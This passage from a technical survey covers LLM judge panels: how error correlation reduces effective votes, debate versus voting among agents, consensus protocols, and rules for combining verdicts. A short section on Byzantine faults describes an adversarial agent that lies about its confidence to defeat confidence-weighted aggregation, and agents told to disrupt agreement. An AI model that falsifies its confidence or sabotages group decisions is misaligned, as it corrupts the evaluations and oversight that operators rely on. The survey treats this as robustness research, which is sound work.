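Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over questions. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly. Two models that are right on 70% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 52% of them. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. For yes-or-no verdicts from two equally accurate judges, this measure equals the error correlation in step 3.

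Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain this trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. It would have been much higher if strong models were similar just because they miss only the trickiest questions, where models tend to choose the same wrong option.

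Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that newer ones have since surpassed, so their exact figures may not apply to a panel built today. Their findings still count against filling a panel with the most accurate judges available. Kohli saw the effect on a small scale. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, while seven-judge panels from the same pool averaged 2.09.

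### Panels that solve the problem themselves

Unlike the judges described so far, which chose from a given set of verdicts, the four models in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) each solved the problem from scratch, without seeing the answer under assessment or the other models' work. The panel's verdict is the most common final answer, and a candidate answer passes if it matches. The models were Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5.

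In one experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem and the panel's answers determined which to keep. On the 30 problems of AIME-2024, a mathematics competition, this method kept a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking Qwen's most common answer. The figures were 72.6% and 65.4% on olympiad problems, and 35.9% and 33.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, where chance could explain the difference. Having Qwen score its own solutions out of ten did worse than taking its most common answer on five of the seven benchmarks, but this did not test an outside judge.

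Liu predicts how such a panel will do from three statistics, all of which require gold items:

- a, the models' average accuracy;
- r, the average correlation between their errors;
- s, the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others too.

Together they give the shared-error floor, the share of problems on which all k models agree on the same wrong answer:

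floor = sᵏ × the product, for j = 0 to k − 1, of ((1 − a)c + j) / (c + j), where c = 1/r − 1.

The product is the probability that all k models are wrong, assuming that problems vary smoothly in difficulty. The factor sᵏ is the probability that they then all give the same wrong answer. For four models with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.47, c is 1.13 and the product is 0.20 × 0.58 × 0.71 × 0.78 = 0.064. All four are therefore wrong on 6.4% of problems, forty times as often as independent models would be. But if s is 0.5, sᵏ is 0.0625, and all four give the same wrong answer on only 0.4% of problems.

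The measured floors differ a lot between subjects:

| Benchmark | Panel accuracy | All four agree on a wrong answer | Accuracy when all four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 4.0% | 92.5% |
| AIME-2024 | 70.0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPQA (science) | 36.9% | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 45.8% | 14.3% | 70.2% |

The 3% floor on GPQA looks small because the four models were unanimous on only 26 of 198 questions. They were wrong on six of those. Liu found that two of the six were grading errors. In the other four, the models shared a habit, such as reporting an energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram. The AIME result is based on only ten unanimous problems.

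Liu's predictions of panel accuracy were off by 2.8 points on average across seven benchmarks. The largest error was on AIME-2025, where Liu predicted 53% and the panel scored 43%. The formula with a single s also fails when several wrong answers are popular. On MMLU-Pro it gives a floor of 41%, nearly three times the real one. Liu corrects this by replacing sᵏ with a sum of similar powers, one for each common wrong answer.

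Liu concedes that this panel does not beat its best member solving alone when the members differ greatly in strength. On programming problems the panel solved 90.9% and its best member 93.3%. On AIME-2025, DeepSeek's most common answer over twelve attempts was right 53.3% of the time, against 43.3% for the panel with one attempt per model. That is a difference of three problems, and DeepSeek had three times as many attempts. On AIME-2024 the panel beat DeepSeek by 70.0% to 63.3%. Liu does not list the members' solo accuracies on the mathematics and science benchmarks, so readers cannot tell whether the panel beat its best member on those. Liu does show that a mixed panel usually beats repeated attempts by an arbitrary member, which is useful to an operator who doesn't know which member is best.

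### Why open answers and two-way verdicts behave differently

Liu attributes the panel's success to models from different families making less correlated errors. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.47, higher than in any of Kohli's three main datasets, and by the usual formula the four models were equivalent to only 1.7 independent votes. Low correlation therefore can't explain why the two results differ. A better explanation is that models can give different wrong answers to an open question, whereas a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

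In Liu's formula, s is always 1 for a yes-or-no verdict, so the four models in the worked example would agree on a wrong verdict 6.4% of the time instead of 0.4%, with the same accuracy and correlation.

When wrong answers are scattered, fewer correct votes are also needed to win. Suppose five independent models are each right 40% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, their majority is right only 32% of the time, because at least three must be right. On an open-ended question where no two wrong answers match, two correct models are enough, and at least two are right 66% of the time.

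Solving first helps more when the judges' wrong answers differ from one another. On MMLU-Pro, models often chose the same wrong answer even with ten options. Judges can also omit the same thing. If five judges each write advice for the patient on warfarin, those that fail to account for regular paracetamol strengthening the drug's effect will all leave out the same warning. Solving first is most promising where the answer is a number, a name or a short piece of code, and where mistakes can take many forms.

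### How many judges, and which

For yes-or-no verdicts, three to five judges is a sensible starting point. In Kohli's data, five judges were worth 1.96 votes on average and nine were worth 2.18, so the last four added little. *Who Judges the Judge?* reports later peaks, at seven or eight judges for one task and at five and eight for another, but its system picks and weights judges separately for each item. An odd number avoids most ties. Li and colleagues found ties on at most 1.3% of items with five or seven judges, and on 2% to 12% with four or eight.

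The supply of gold items may limit the panel's size too. Five yes-or-no judges can produce 32 different patterns of verdicts, and nine can produce 512. An operator who wants to use human labels to learn what each pattern means will soon run out of examples. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) therefore recommends adding a judge only if its information is worth the extra labelling. A plain majority vote does not need this extra labelling.

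Running one judge several times is a poor substitute for adding a different judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that errors across repeated runs had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. On one benchmark, running the smallest Qwen3 judge five times instead of once raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Choosing judges from different model families is a reasonable default, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors won't overlap. Scarinci and colleagues got 91.8% accuracy from three families with one prompt each and 89.9% from one family with three prompts. In Kohli's panel, however, pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was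 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Liu found lower correlation across families on average, but on three of five benchmarks a panel of three Qwen models had less correlated errors than the mixed panel.

Judges from different developers can also share a bias, which averaging their scores does not remove. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* used three judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, for diversity. Their scores were so close that the median had no clear advantage over the mean, and as a panel they were consistently stricter than the physicians.

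Replacing a top-scoring judge with a weaker one whose errors are different can make a panel more accurate. Li and colleagues tried every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 judges on four datasets. For every dataset and panel size, some other panel was both more accurate than the panel of top scorers and more varied in its errors. Replacing one or two top scorers was enough to raise accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The removed judges ranked in the top six, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. Li and colleagues measured these small gains on the same items they had used to choose the panels, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

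Learned weights can make weak judges useful. When Douven trained a rule to combine 15 models' forecasts, the models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights, while individual accuracy made almost no difference. A simple average of the same forecasts did worse than answering 50% every time. An operator using a plain majority should therefore be wary of adding a weak judge just because its errors are different.

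An operator can start with the most accurate judge and try adding pairs of reasonably accurate judges whose errors correlate weakly with the first judge's and with each other's. The operator keeps a pair only if it makes the majority verdict more accurate on gold items that were not used to choose the judges. If no pair helps, the operator should use the best judge alone.

The last choice is whether a judge may grade models from its own family. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. This happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. In Goel and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B to be right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions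 of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic favouritism on clinical tasks, so the effect may depend on the task.

Excluding judges from grading their own family's outputs is easy, but it can distort comparisons between models. If five judges grade chatbots from their own five developers, each chatbot faces a different panel of four, and one may score higher only because the strictest judge was excluded from its panel. Using judges from developers with no model in the comparison avoids this.

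Excluding judges by family doesn't remove every biased judge, either. All nine of Goel and colleagues' judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other developers, even after the analysis allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues recommend using gold items to check how accurately each judge grades each model. This would show which judges are too lenient towards a particular model, whoever made it.

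## Whether the judges should confer before voting

Judges who err on different items can lose that advantage if they read one another's verdicts before voting. In the warfarin example, conferring could help or hurt. Judge D could point out that regular paracetamol strengthens warfarin's effect, and A, B and C could recognise this and change their verdicts. Or D and E could see that three colleagues accepted the answer and drop a correct objection.

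The operator has four main options:

- Separate votes: each judge reports without seeing the others, and the operator counts the verdicts.
- One exchange of reasons: each judge reports a verdict with its reasons, reads the others' and reports again.
- Repeated debate: the exchange continues for a fixed number of rounds before the operator counts the verdicts.
- An agreement protocol: the exchange continues until all or most of the judges give the same verdict, or until time runs out.

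Five judges take five model calls to vote separately, ten with one exchange and thirty with a five-round debate. Conferring is worth the extra calls only if it beats a plain vote of the same judges, which is harder than beating a single judge.

### The argument that debate adds nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, studied debates in which several copies of one model, called agents, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They proved that, under a simple model of how agents revise, debate doesn't change an agent's expected chance of being right. The model has four steps:

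1. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer. With a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on a wrong one, it answers correctly 60% of the time.
2. All the agents answer, and each sees every answer, including its own.
3. Each agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.
4. The agents answer again using the new weights.

Suppose five agents start with weights of 6 and 4. On average, three of them answer correctly, which changes the weights to 9 and 6, still 60%. If all five happen to be right, the weights become 11 and 4, and each agent's chance of being right rises to 73%. If only one is right, they become 7 and 8, and the chance falls to 47%. Averaged over everything that could happen, the chance stays at exactly 60%. For n agents with a total weight of A each and a probability p of being right,

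expected new probability = (A × p + n × p) / (A + n) = p.

Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, a martingale.

In this model, the whole gain in accuracy comes from the majority vote, and debating first slightly reduces it. When five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time, or 67.5% if they debate for one round first. The debate makes all five update on the same set of answers, so an unlucky first round pushes them all toward the wrong answer.

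The conclusion depends heavily on step 3. An agent that only counts answers can't be persuaded by a good argument, so the model excludes the main reason for holding a debate. Experiments are needed to test whether real agents behave as if they were only counting.

### The seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and among five copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by a vote on the agents' first answers and by a vote after two rounds of debate in which every agent saw all the others' answers.

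| Benchmark | Qwen, vote | Qwen, debate | Llama, vote | Llama, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
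| HH-RLHF (better of two responses) | 48.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Average | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

Debate beat a single agent answering alone, which averaged 72.1% for Qwen and 62.0% for Llama. Voting beat debate by about three points with both models, and five rounds of debate did worse than two.

Most of the vote's lead comes from the two mathematics benchmarks. On the other five, debate was ahead by an average of 1.3 points with Qwen and behind by 1.4 with Llama, so the two methods were roughly even. HH-RLHF is the only benchmark that resembles judging, and both methods performed at about chance level on it. These results are good evidence that debate is a poor way to improve on a vote in mathematics, but weak evidence about judging.

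Individual agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat between debate rounds on most benchmarks, as the martingale argument predicts. However, these measurements seem to start after the first exchange. A Qwen agent working alone was right on 81% of the arithmetic questions, while the agents averaged 54% in the first recorded round. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. The martingale argument doesn't predict drops like these, so the first exchange may have made the agents less accurate.

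Earlier studies reported that debate beat voting, but some of that advantage may have come from software that misread correct answers. When Choi and colleagues extracted the GSM8K answers with an older method, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they required every agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

### What would break the result

The proof requires each agent's chance of being right to equal the average among the agents whose answers it sees, including itself. This holds when identical agents all see one another, but it can fail when they see only their neighbours. Suppose three agents stand in a line, each with a weight of 1 on the correct answer and 1 on a wrong one, and only the first answers correctly. After they update on the answers they see, their chances of being right are 50%, 40% and 25%. The middle agent sees all three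 answers, and these chances average 38%, so its own chance should fall slightly, on average, at the next update. In practice, accuracy stayed roughly flat when Choi and colleagues tested agents connected in a ring.

The condition also fails when the agents differ. An agent will tend to improve if it listens to stronger agents and get worse if it listens to weaker ones. The group's overall belief still shouldn't change on average if all agents see one another and have the same total weight. When the researchers gave copies of Qwen different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate result on the medical questions was 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for voting, a difference of five questions out of 272.

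For an operator, the most important exception to the result is when correct answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues imitated the ideal case by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. This raised Qwen's average to 82.9% after five rounds, but it requires knowing the answers. They also tried two practical substitutes. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In the other, agents adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both reached about 76% with two rounds, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the 76.9% from voting.

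Evidence also suggests that models don't simply count or average opinions. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight small models changed the probability they gave to a claim after seeing a peer's opinion, across 73,080 exchanges. Some updated probabilities fell outside the range between the two opinions, and some moved away from the peer's. Exchanges could also push the average opinion steadily in one direction. In simulations based on these measurements, groups built from four of the eight models became confident in false claims, however their members were connected.

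These groups had up to 10,000 agents and many more exchanges than a panel of judges would. If each exchange raised the average by one percentage point, going from 30% to near certainty would take about 70 exchanges. A smaller drift could still affect a panel. If judges drift towards agreeing that answers are acceptable, they will do better on acceptable answers and worse on unacceptable ones, and their overall accuracy may hardly change. Operators should therefore measure how conferring affects accuracy on acceptable answers and on unacceptable answers separately.

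### Experiments with judges

*SLMJury* tested debate among judges. Three small models received a question, a reference answer and a student's solution, and each decided separately whether the solution was correct. They then criticised one another's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds, stopping early if they all agreed. If they never did, the majority decided.

Every debate was less accurate than its strongest member working alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.04% by debating, while the model alone scored 87.81%. For Phi-4-mini the figures were 86.92% and 87.61%. The best debate among different models scored 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member. The panels that voted did about as well as the best single judge, but the debates used other combinations of judges, so the study doesn't show how the debating judges would have done by voting instead.

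*SLMJury* suggests that a yes-or-no verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can spread to a judge that was right. That explanation seems plausible when every judge already has the reference answer, but it may not apply to the warfarin question, where one judge could know a fact the others missed.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of reading arguments from the effect of judges talking to one another. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about a scientific or technological topic. The judges read this debate and chose the claim they thought was true. In some conditions, they then discussed it with one another and chose again.

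The human part of the study had 507 participants. Reading the debate raised the accuracy of small groups' majority votes from 43.1% to 62.5%, but deliberating afterwards did not help. People who discussed the question in small groups were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When one person deliberated with two AI models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

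The researchers told about half of the AI judges on each panel to start from a false belief about the topic, so many of the accuracies below are close to 50%.

| AI panel | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.9% | 48.1% |
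| Seven judges drawn from five different models | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Requiring agreement did the most harm. Scores fell from 92.6% to 81.9% for panels of three whose instructions had most members start from the true belief. Only the mixed panel of seven clearly improved in the table.

This gain is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a mixed panel should deliberate instead of voting. Except where agreement was required, the figures are the average accuracy of individual judges, not of the panel's majority. If four of seven judges are right and they convince the other three, average accuracy rises from 57% to 100%, but the majority verdict was already correct. Carro and colleagues did not test voting with mixed panels. They also gave the judges in mixed panels different demographic personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models alone.

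The rates at which judges changed their minds support the same conclusion. In the mixed panels of seven, judges in a wrong minority switched to the correct answer 27.8% of the time, and judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 11.1% of the time. In panels of seven copies of one model, the figures were 8.6% and 16.5%. Mixed panels therefore seem better at correcting mistaken dissenters and less likely to sway correct ones. But a dissenter who joins the majority can't change the majority verdict, so none of these switches made a panel's vote more accurate.

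Mixed panels lost accuracy in *SLMJury* and gained it in Carro and colleagues' study, but the baselines differed. *SLMJury* compared each debate's accuracy with that of its strongest member, whereas Carro and colleagues compared the judges' average accuracy before and after deliberation. Both results could occur in the same panel if deliberating with the strongest judge made the weaker ones more accurate, but still less accurate than the strongest.

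### Seeing what others said

Seeing other opinions can change a judge's verdict even without a discussion. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, first tested this on models answering questions. Each model answered once, read statements attributed to six named people and answered again. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a classifier measured how strongly the second answer supported a particular wrong claim. Average support was 14.2% when the model saw no statements, 9.0% when all six people were right and 32.6% when all six were wrong.

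Wrong peers did over three times as much harm, in percentage points, as correct peers did good. This is partly because the models rarely supported the wrong claim to begin with, so correct peers had little to improve. Still, the result suggests that conferring will do the most harm on misleading items, where most judges are wrong and so a correct judge sees mostly wrong opinions.

Guerra and colleagues then had six judges rate identical answers from 1 to 5, with and without the six people's statements, so any systematic change in the ratings came from the judge. Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed on TruthfulQA. An operator therefore can't remove the effect by applying the same correction to every judge.

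The experiment doesn't show whether the judges were following the crowd, because the analysis did not record whether the answer being rated agreed with the crowd. The statements were also scripted answers to the question, not other judges' verdicts, so a real exchange between judges could have different effects.

Judges rated the answering models' revised answers 0.07 to 0.15 points lower when the models saw opinions attributed to named people than when they saw the same content as plain text. Repeating the content six times without names made little difference. If judges read one another's reasons, it's probably safer to leave out who gave them.

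A reference answer is more reliable than other judges' opinions. When given one, the four open-weight judges rated known correct answers an average of 3.3 points higher than known wrong ones, compared with 1.6 points without one.

### Protocols that run until the judges agree

Computer scientists have long studied how a group of machines can agree when some are faulty. In a Byzantine fault, a member may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different members. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. The classical result is that a protocol can guarantee agreement only if fewer than one third of the members are faulty. A group of four or five can tolerate one faulty member, and a group of seven can tolerate two.

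A group of three can't tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose C is faulty and tells A "accept" but tells B "reject". B then tells A that C said "reject", and A can't tell whether C sent two different messages or B is lying about what C said. The limit applies when members lack a way to prove who said what, such as digital signatures.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can agree when none of them is faulty. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents proposed numbers, gave their reasons and voted on whether to stop. They succeeded if they all settled on one of the starting numbers within 50 rounds. No number was better than any other, and no agent had a reason to prefer its own.

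Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. An ordinary program could have solved this task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. Most failed runs never finished, rather than settling on a bad number. Merely mentioning that some agents might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding even one agent instructed to disrupt the group sharply reduced success.

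Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, seem to have found the opposite. They report that groups of seven agents could give correct answers even when six members were faulty, far more than the classical limit allows. But their task was much easier in two ways.

The first is that their faulty agents were weaker models that tried to answer correctly rather than disrupt the group. Each subject had ten hand-picked questions with known answers. In the initial test, the sound agent was GPT-4o-mini and the six faulty ones were GPT-3.5-turbo. On mathematics questions, with every agent connected to every other, the group was right 90% of the time. But the agents' first answers were already right 63% of the time on average, so the faulty agents were right on more than half of the questions.

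The other is that the agents could judge from an answer's content whether it was right. Zheng and colleagues built on this with a method that favours the answer with the highest average confidence, so one confident agent can prevail over six others. The best version estimated confidence from each model's internal activity, using a classifier trained on correct and incorrect answers. With all agents connected, this version was right on every question, even though only the one sound agent was right at first. When the agents stated their own confidence instead, the group was right on 30% of the safety questions.

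The two studies are compatible because they set different tasks. Berdoz and colleagues' agents had to agree on an arbitrary number, whereas Zheng and colleagues' agents had to find a correct answer, which agents can converge on even when they reason separately. Neither result overturns the classical limit, which applies when members may behave in any way. Judging is closer to the second task because there is usually a correct verdict to find, but judges with the same blind spot can also agree on a wrong one.

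An agent that lies about its confidence can defeat the method. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested it with four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that always claimed complete confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, with all agents connected, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% after they exchanged answers. In their alternative, each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores up to three of the lowest-scoring ones, provided they score below its own. Average accuracy was then 69.5% both before and after the exchange, so the alternative prevented the damage but did not make the agents more accurate. With five agents and two rounds, it would take 25 model calls.

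Most panels don't need an agreement protocol. These protocols are for groups with no trusted central party, while a panel usually has an operator whose software can collect and count every verdict. If the judges disagree, the count records the disagreement, which is more useful than a unanimous verdict that some judges reached by giving in.

### A rule of practice

Record separate verdicts first, and let the judges confer only where a test has shown that it helps. In practice:

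1. Collect every judge's verdict and reasons before any judge sees another's. Guerra and colleagues suggest the same order for judges that evaluate a discussion: rate the answer blind, then record whether seeing the discussion changes the rating.
2. Use the vote on these separate verdicts as the default.
3. On gold items, let the judges exchange reasons once and vote again. Leave out names, and don't require agreement.
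4. Compare the two votes on the items where they differ, looking separately at acceptable and unacceptable answers. Suppose the exchange changes the majority verdict on 20 of 200 gold items, correcting 14 and spoiling 6. If conferring made no real difference, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 6% of the time, so the operator should test more items before relying on it.
5. If the exchange helps, use it only for the kind of item tested, and keep the original verdicts, since the operator may still have to decide whether to trust a majority that was overturned.

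## Combining yes-or-no verdicts

The operator needs a rule that turns the judges' verdicts into one. The most accurate rule picks whichever answer is more probable given all the verdicts. To calculate that probability exactly, the operator would need to know how accurate each judge is and how the judges' errors overlap. A simple count uses neither, while more demanding rules use estimates of one or both and can do worse than a count when the estimates are wrong.

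### Majorities and thresholds

A majority vote needs no data about the judges. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that it is the best possible rule when the judges are independent, they are equally accurate, and neither answer is more likely in advance.

A majority vote also treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly. Accepting dangerous advice about warfarin is worse than rejecting sound advice, so the operator may want more than a bare majority before accepting. Expected cost is lowest if the panel accepts only when

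probability that the answer is acceptable > cost of a false acceptance / (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection).

If a false acceptance costs nine times as much as a false rejection, the probability has to exceed 90%.

Suppose five independent judges are each right 80% of the time and half of all answers are acceptable. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is acceptable by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each rejection divides them by 4. Three acceptances and two rejections give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, which is too low. Four acceptances and one rejection give 64 to 1, or 98%, so the panel should require four. Requiring four acceptances instead of three cuts the share of unacceptable answers that the panel accepts from 5.8% to 0.7%, but raises the share of acceptable answers that it rejects from 5.8% to 26.3%.

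The right threshold also depends on the share of acceptable answers in the batch. If 90% are acceptable, the odds start at 9 to 1, and three acceptances out of five raise them to 36 to 1, a probability of 97%, so three acceptances are enough. Errors that the judges share make all these probabilities too extreme, which matters most when deciding whether to trust a unanimous panel.

### Weights for judges of unequal accuracy

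If the operator has gold items, it can give better judges more weight. Suppose judge j is right with probability pⱼ, whichever answer is correct. Its acceptance multiplies the odds by pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ) and its rejection divides them by the same number. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each judge gets the weight

wⱼ = log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)).

If wrongly accepting is as bad as wrongly rejecting, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct before any judge votes, the panel accepts when the accepting judges have more total weight than the rejecting ones. If the judges are independent, this rule gives the more probable answer for every pattern of verdicts, so no other rule can be more accurate.

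With natural logarithms, a 90% judge has a weight of 2.20 and a 60% judge has a weight of 0.41. Two 60% judges have a combined weight of 0.81, so the earlier panel of 90%, 60% and 60% judges always follows its best member. It would take six 60% judges to outvote the 90% judge. Using the accuracies themselves as weights would wrongly let the two 60% judges outvote the 90% judge, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.9.

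When a judge is lenient or strict, its acceptances and rejections should count differently. For example, if a lenient judge accepts 95% of acceptable answers and 40% of unacceptable ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is acceptable by about 2.4 (0.95/0.40), while its rejection divides them by 12 (0.60/0.05).

A judge's score on a few gold items may be due to luck. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, allows for this by giving a judge that was right on c of n gold items the weight log((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)). A judge that was right on 3 of 4 items gets 0.69, and one that was right on 75 of 100 gets 1.07. A judge with no record gets zero. A judge that is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, which reverses its verdicts and makes them as informative as those of a judge that is right 70% of the time.

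Li argues that operators should therefore keep weak judges. On four benchmarks, Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with the five most accurate judges from each. After correction for overconfidence, the full panels gave better probabilities on all four, as measured by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. On RewardBench 2, the loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top five. This result concerns confidence, so dropping weak judges could still improve plain accuracy. The finding also needs replication, because a loss of 0.006 means giving the correct response a typical probability of 99.4%, which is surprisingly high for a benchmark of hard comparisons.

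### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Gold items are scarce, but verdicts are cheap. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each judge's accuracy from the verdicts alone:

1. Give every item a provisional answer, such as the majority verdict.
2. For each judge, compute how often it accepts the provisionally acceptable items and how often it rejects the others. Record what share of all items is acceptable.
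3. Use these rates to compute the probability that each item is acceptable, multiplying odds as above.
4. Return to step 2, but count an item with a 70% probability as 0.7 of an acceptable item and 0.3 of an unacceptable one. Stop when the estimates settle.

Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time, B and C are each right 70% of the time, and all three are independent. On the first pass, A matches the majority on 87% of items and B and C each match it on 79%. With enough items, further passes bring the estimates to 90%, 70% and 70%. The rule then returns A's verdict even when B and C both disagree, which raises the panel's accuracy from 87% to 90%.

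This works because independent judges can agree often only if both are accurate. If a and b are the accuracies of A and B, and each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of answer, then

2 × (share of items on which A and B agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

In the example, A agrees with B and with C on 66% of items each, and B agrees with C on 58%. Only two sets of accuracies for A, B and C fit these figures, either 90%, 70% and 70% or 10%, 30% and 30%. The verdicts don't show which set is right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the set that agrees better with the majority, which assumes that the majority is usually right.

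Shared errors can badly distort the method's estimates. Suppose B and C are still right 70% of the time but make many of the same mistakes, so they agree with each other on 90% of items and each agrees with A on 66%. From these rates, the method estimates accuracies of 68% for A and 95% for B and C, so it gives the lowest weight to A, the best judge on the panel.

### The surprisingly popular answer

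In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed another way to use agreement, for questions that most people get wrong. Each person answers and predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose D and E reject the warfarin answer and expect 35% of judges to do so, because they know the drug interaction is easy to miss. A, B and C accept the answer and expect 10% of judges to reject it. The average prediction is 20%, but 40% of the panel rejects the answer, so "unacceptable" wins even though it is the minority verdict.

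Ai and colleagues adapted this rule to language models. Instead of asking for predictions, they used the models' answers to a batch of questions to estimate how often one model gives an answer when another does. They proved that, for independent models at least as good as chance, this version gives the correct answer a smaller average lead than a majority vote does. Their inverse rule uses the prediction that each model's opposite answer would have implied, and it gives the correct answer a larger average lead than majority voting does.

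With two options, both rules are weighted votes. The inverse rule weights each judge by how often, on average, it agrees with the others, and the surprisingly popular rule weights each judge by how often it disagrees with them. When judges are independent and better than chance, the more accurate ones agree with the others more often, so the inverse rule gives them more weight.

Ai and colleagues attribute the surprisingly popular rule's poor performance to language models having less of the shared bias that it corrects in human crowds. But their version also uses predictions averaged over a whole batch, which can't reflect a judge's knowledge that others will miss a particular omission. The rule depends on that knowledge in the warfarin example. Their result is therefore little evidence of what would happen if an operator asked the judges for predictions.

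Ai and colleagues also estimated the models' accuracies without labels and used them in the log-odds weights. One version found the accuracies that best explained how often the models agreed. The other measured each model against the inverse rule's answers, much like one round of Dawid-Skene. With GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, the two versions scored the same:

| Data | Majority | Inverse rule | Estimated log-odds weights | Best single model |
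|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (better of two responses) | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| ARMMAN (who will leave a maternal health programme) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| MMLU (questions with four options) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |

These gains are small, and some of them come from the even number of judges. With four judges and two options, the inverse rule could overturn a 3–1 vote only if one judge's agreement rate exceeded the other three combined, which is practically impossible. The rule's whole gain on UltraFeedback and ARMMAN therefore comes from breaking 2–2 ties, which a panel of five wouldn't have. Some panels that included weaker models gained more, up to 14.2 points.

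### When two judges are really one

Suppose two judges accept an answer and a third rejects it. Each is right 80% of the time, and half of all answers are acceptable. If all three are independent, the odds are 4 × 4 / 4 = 4 to 1, so the answer is acceptable with probability 80%. But if the first two always give the same verdict, the second acceptance adds no information, so the odds are 4 / 4 = 1 to 1 and the probability is 50%.

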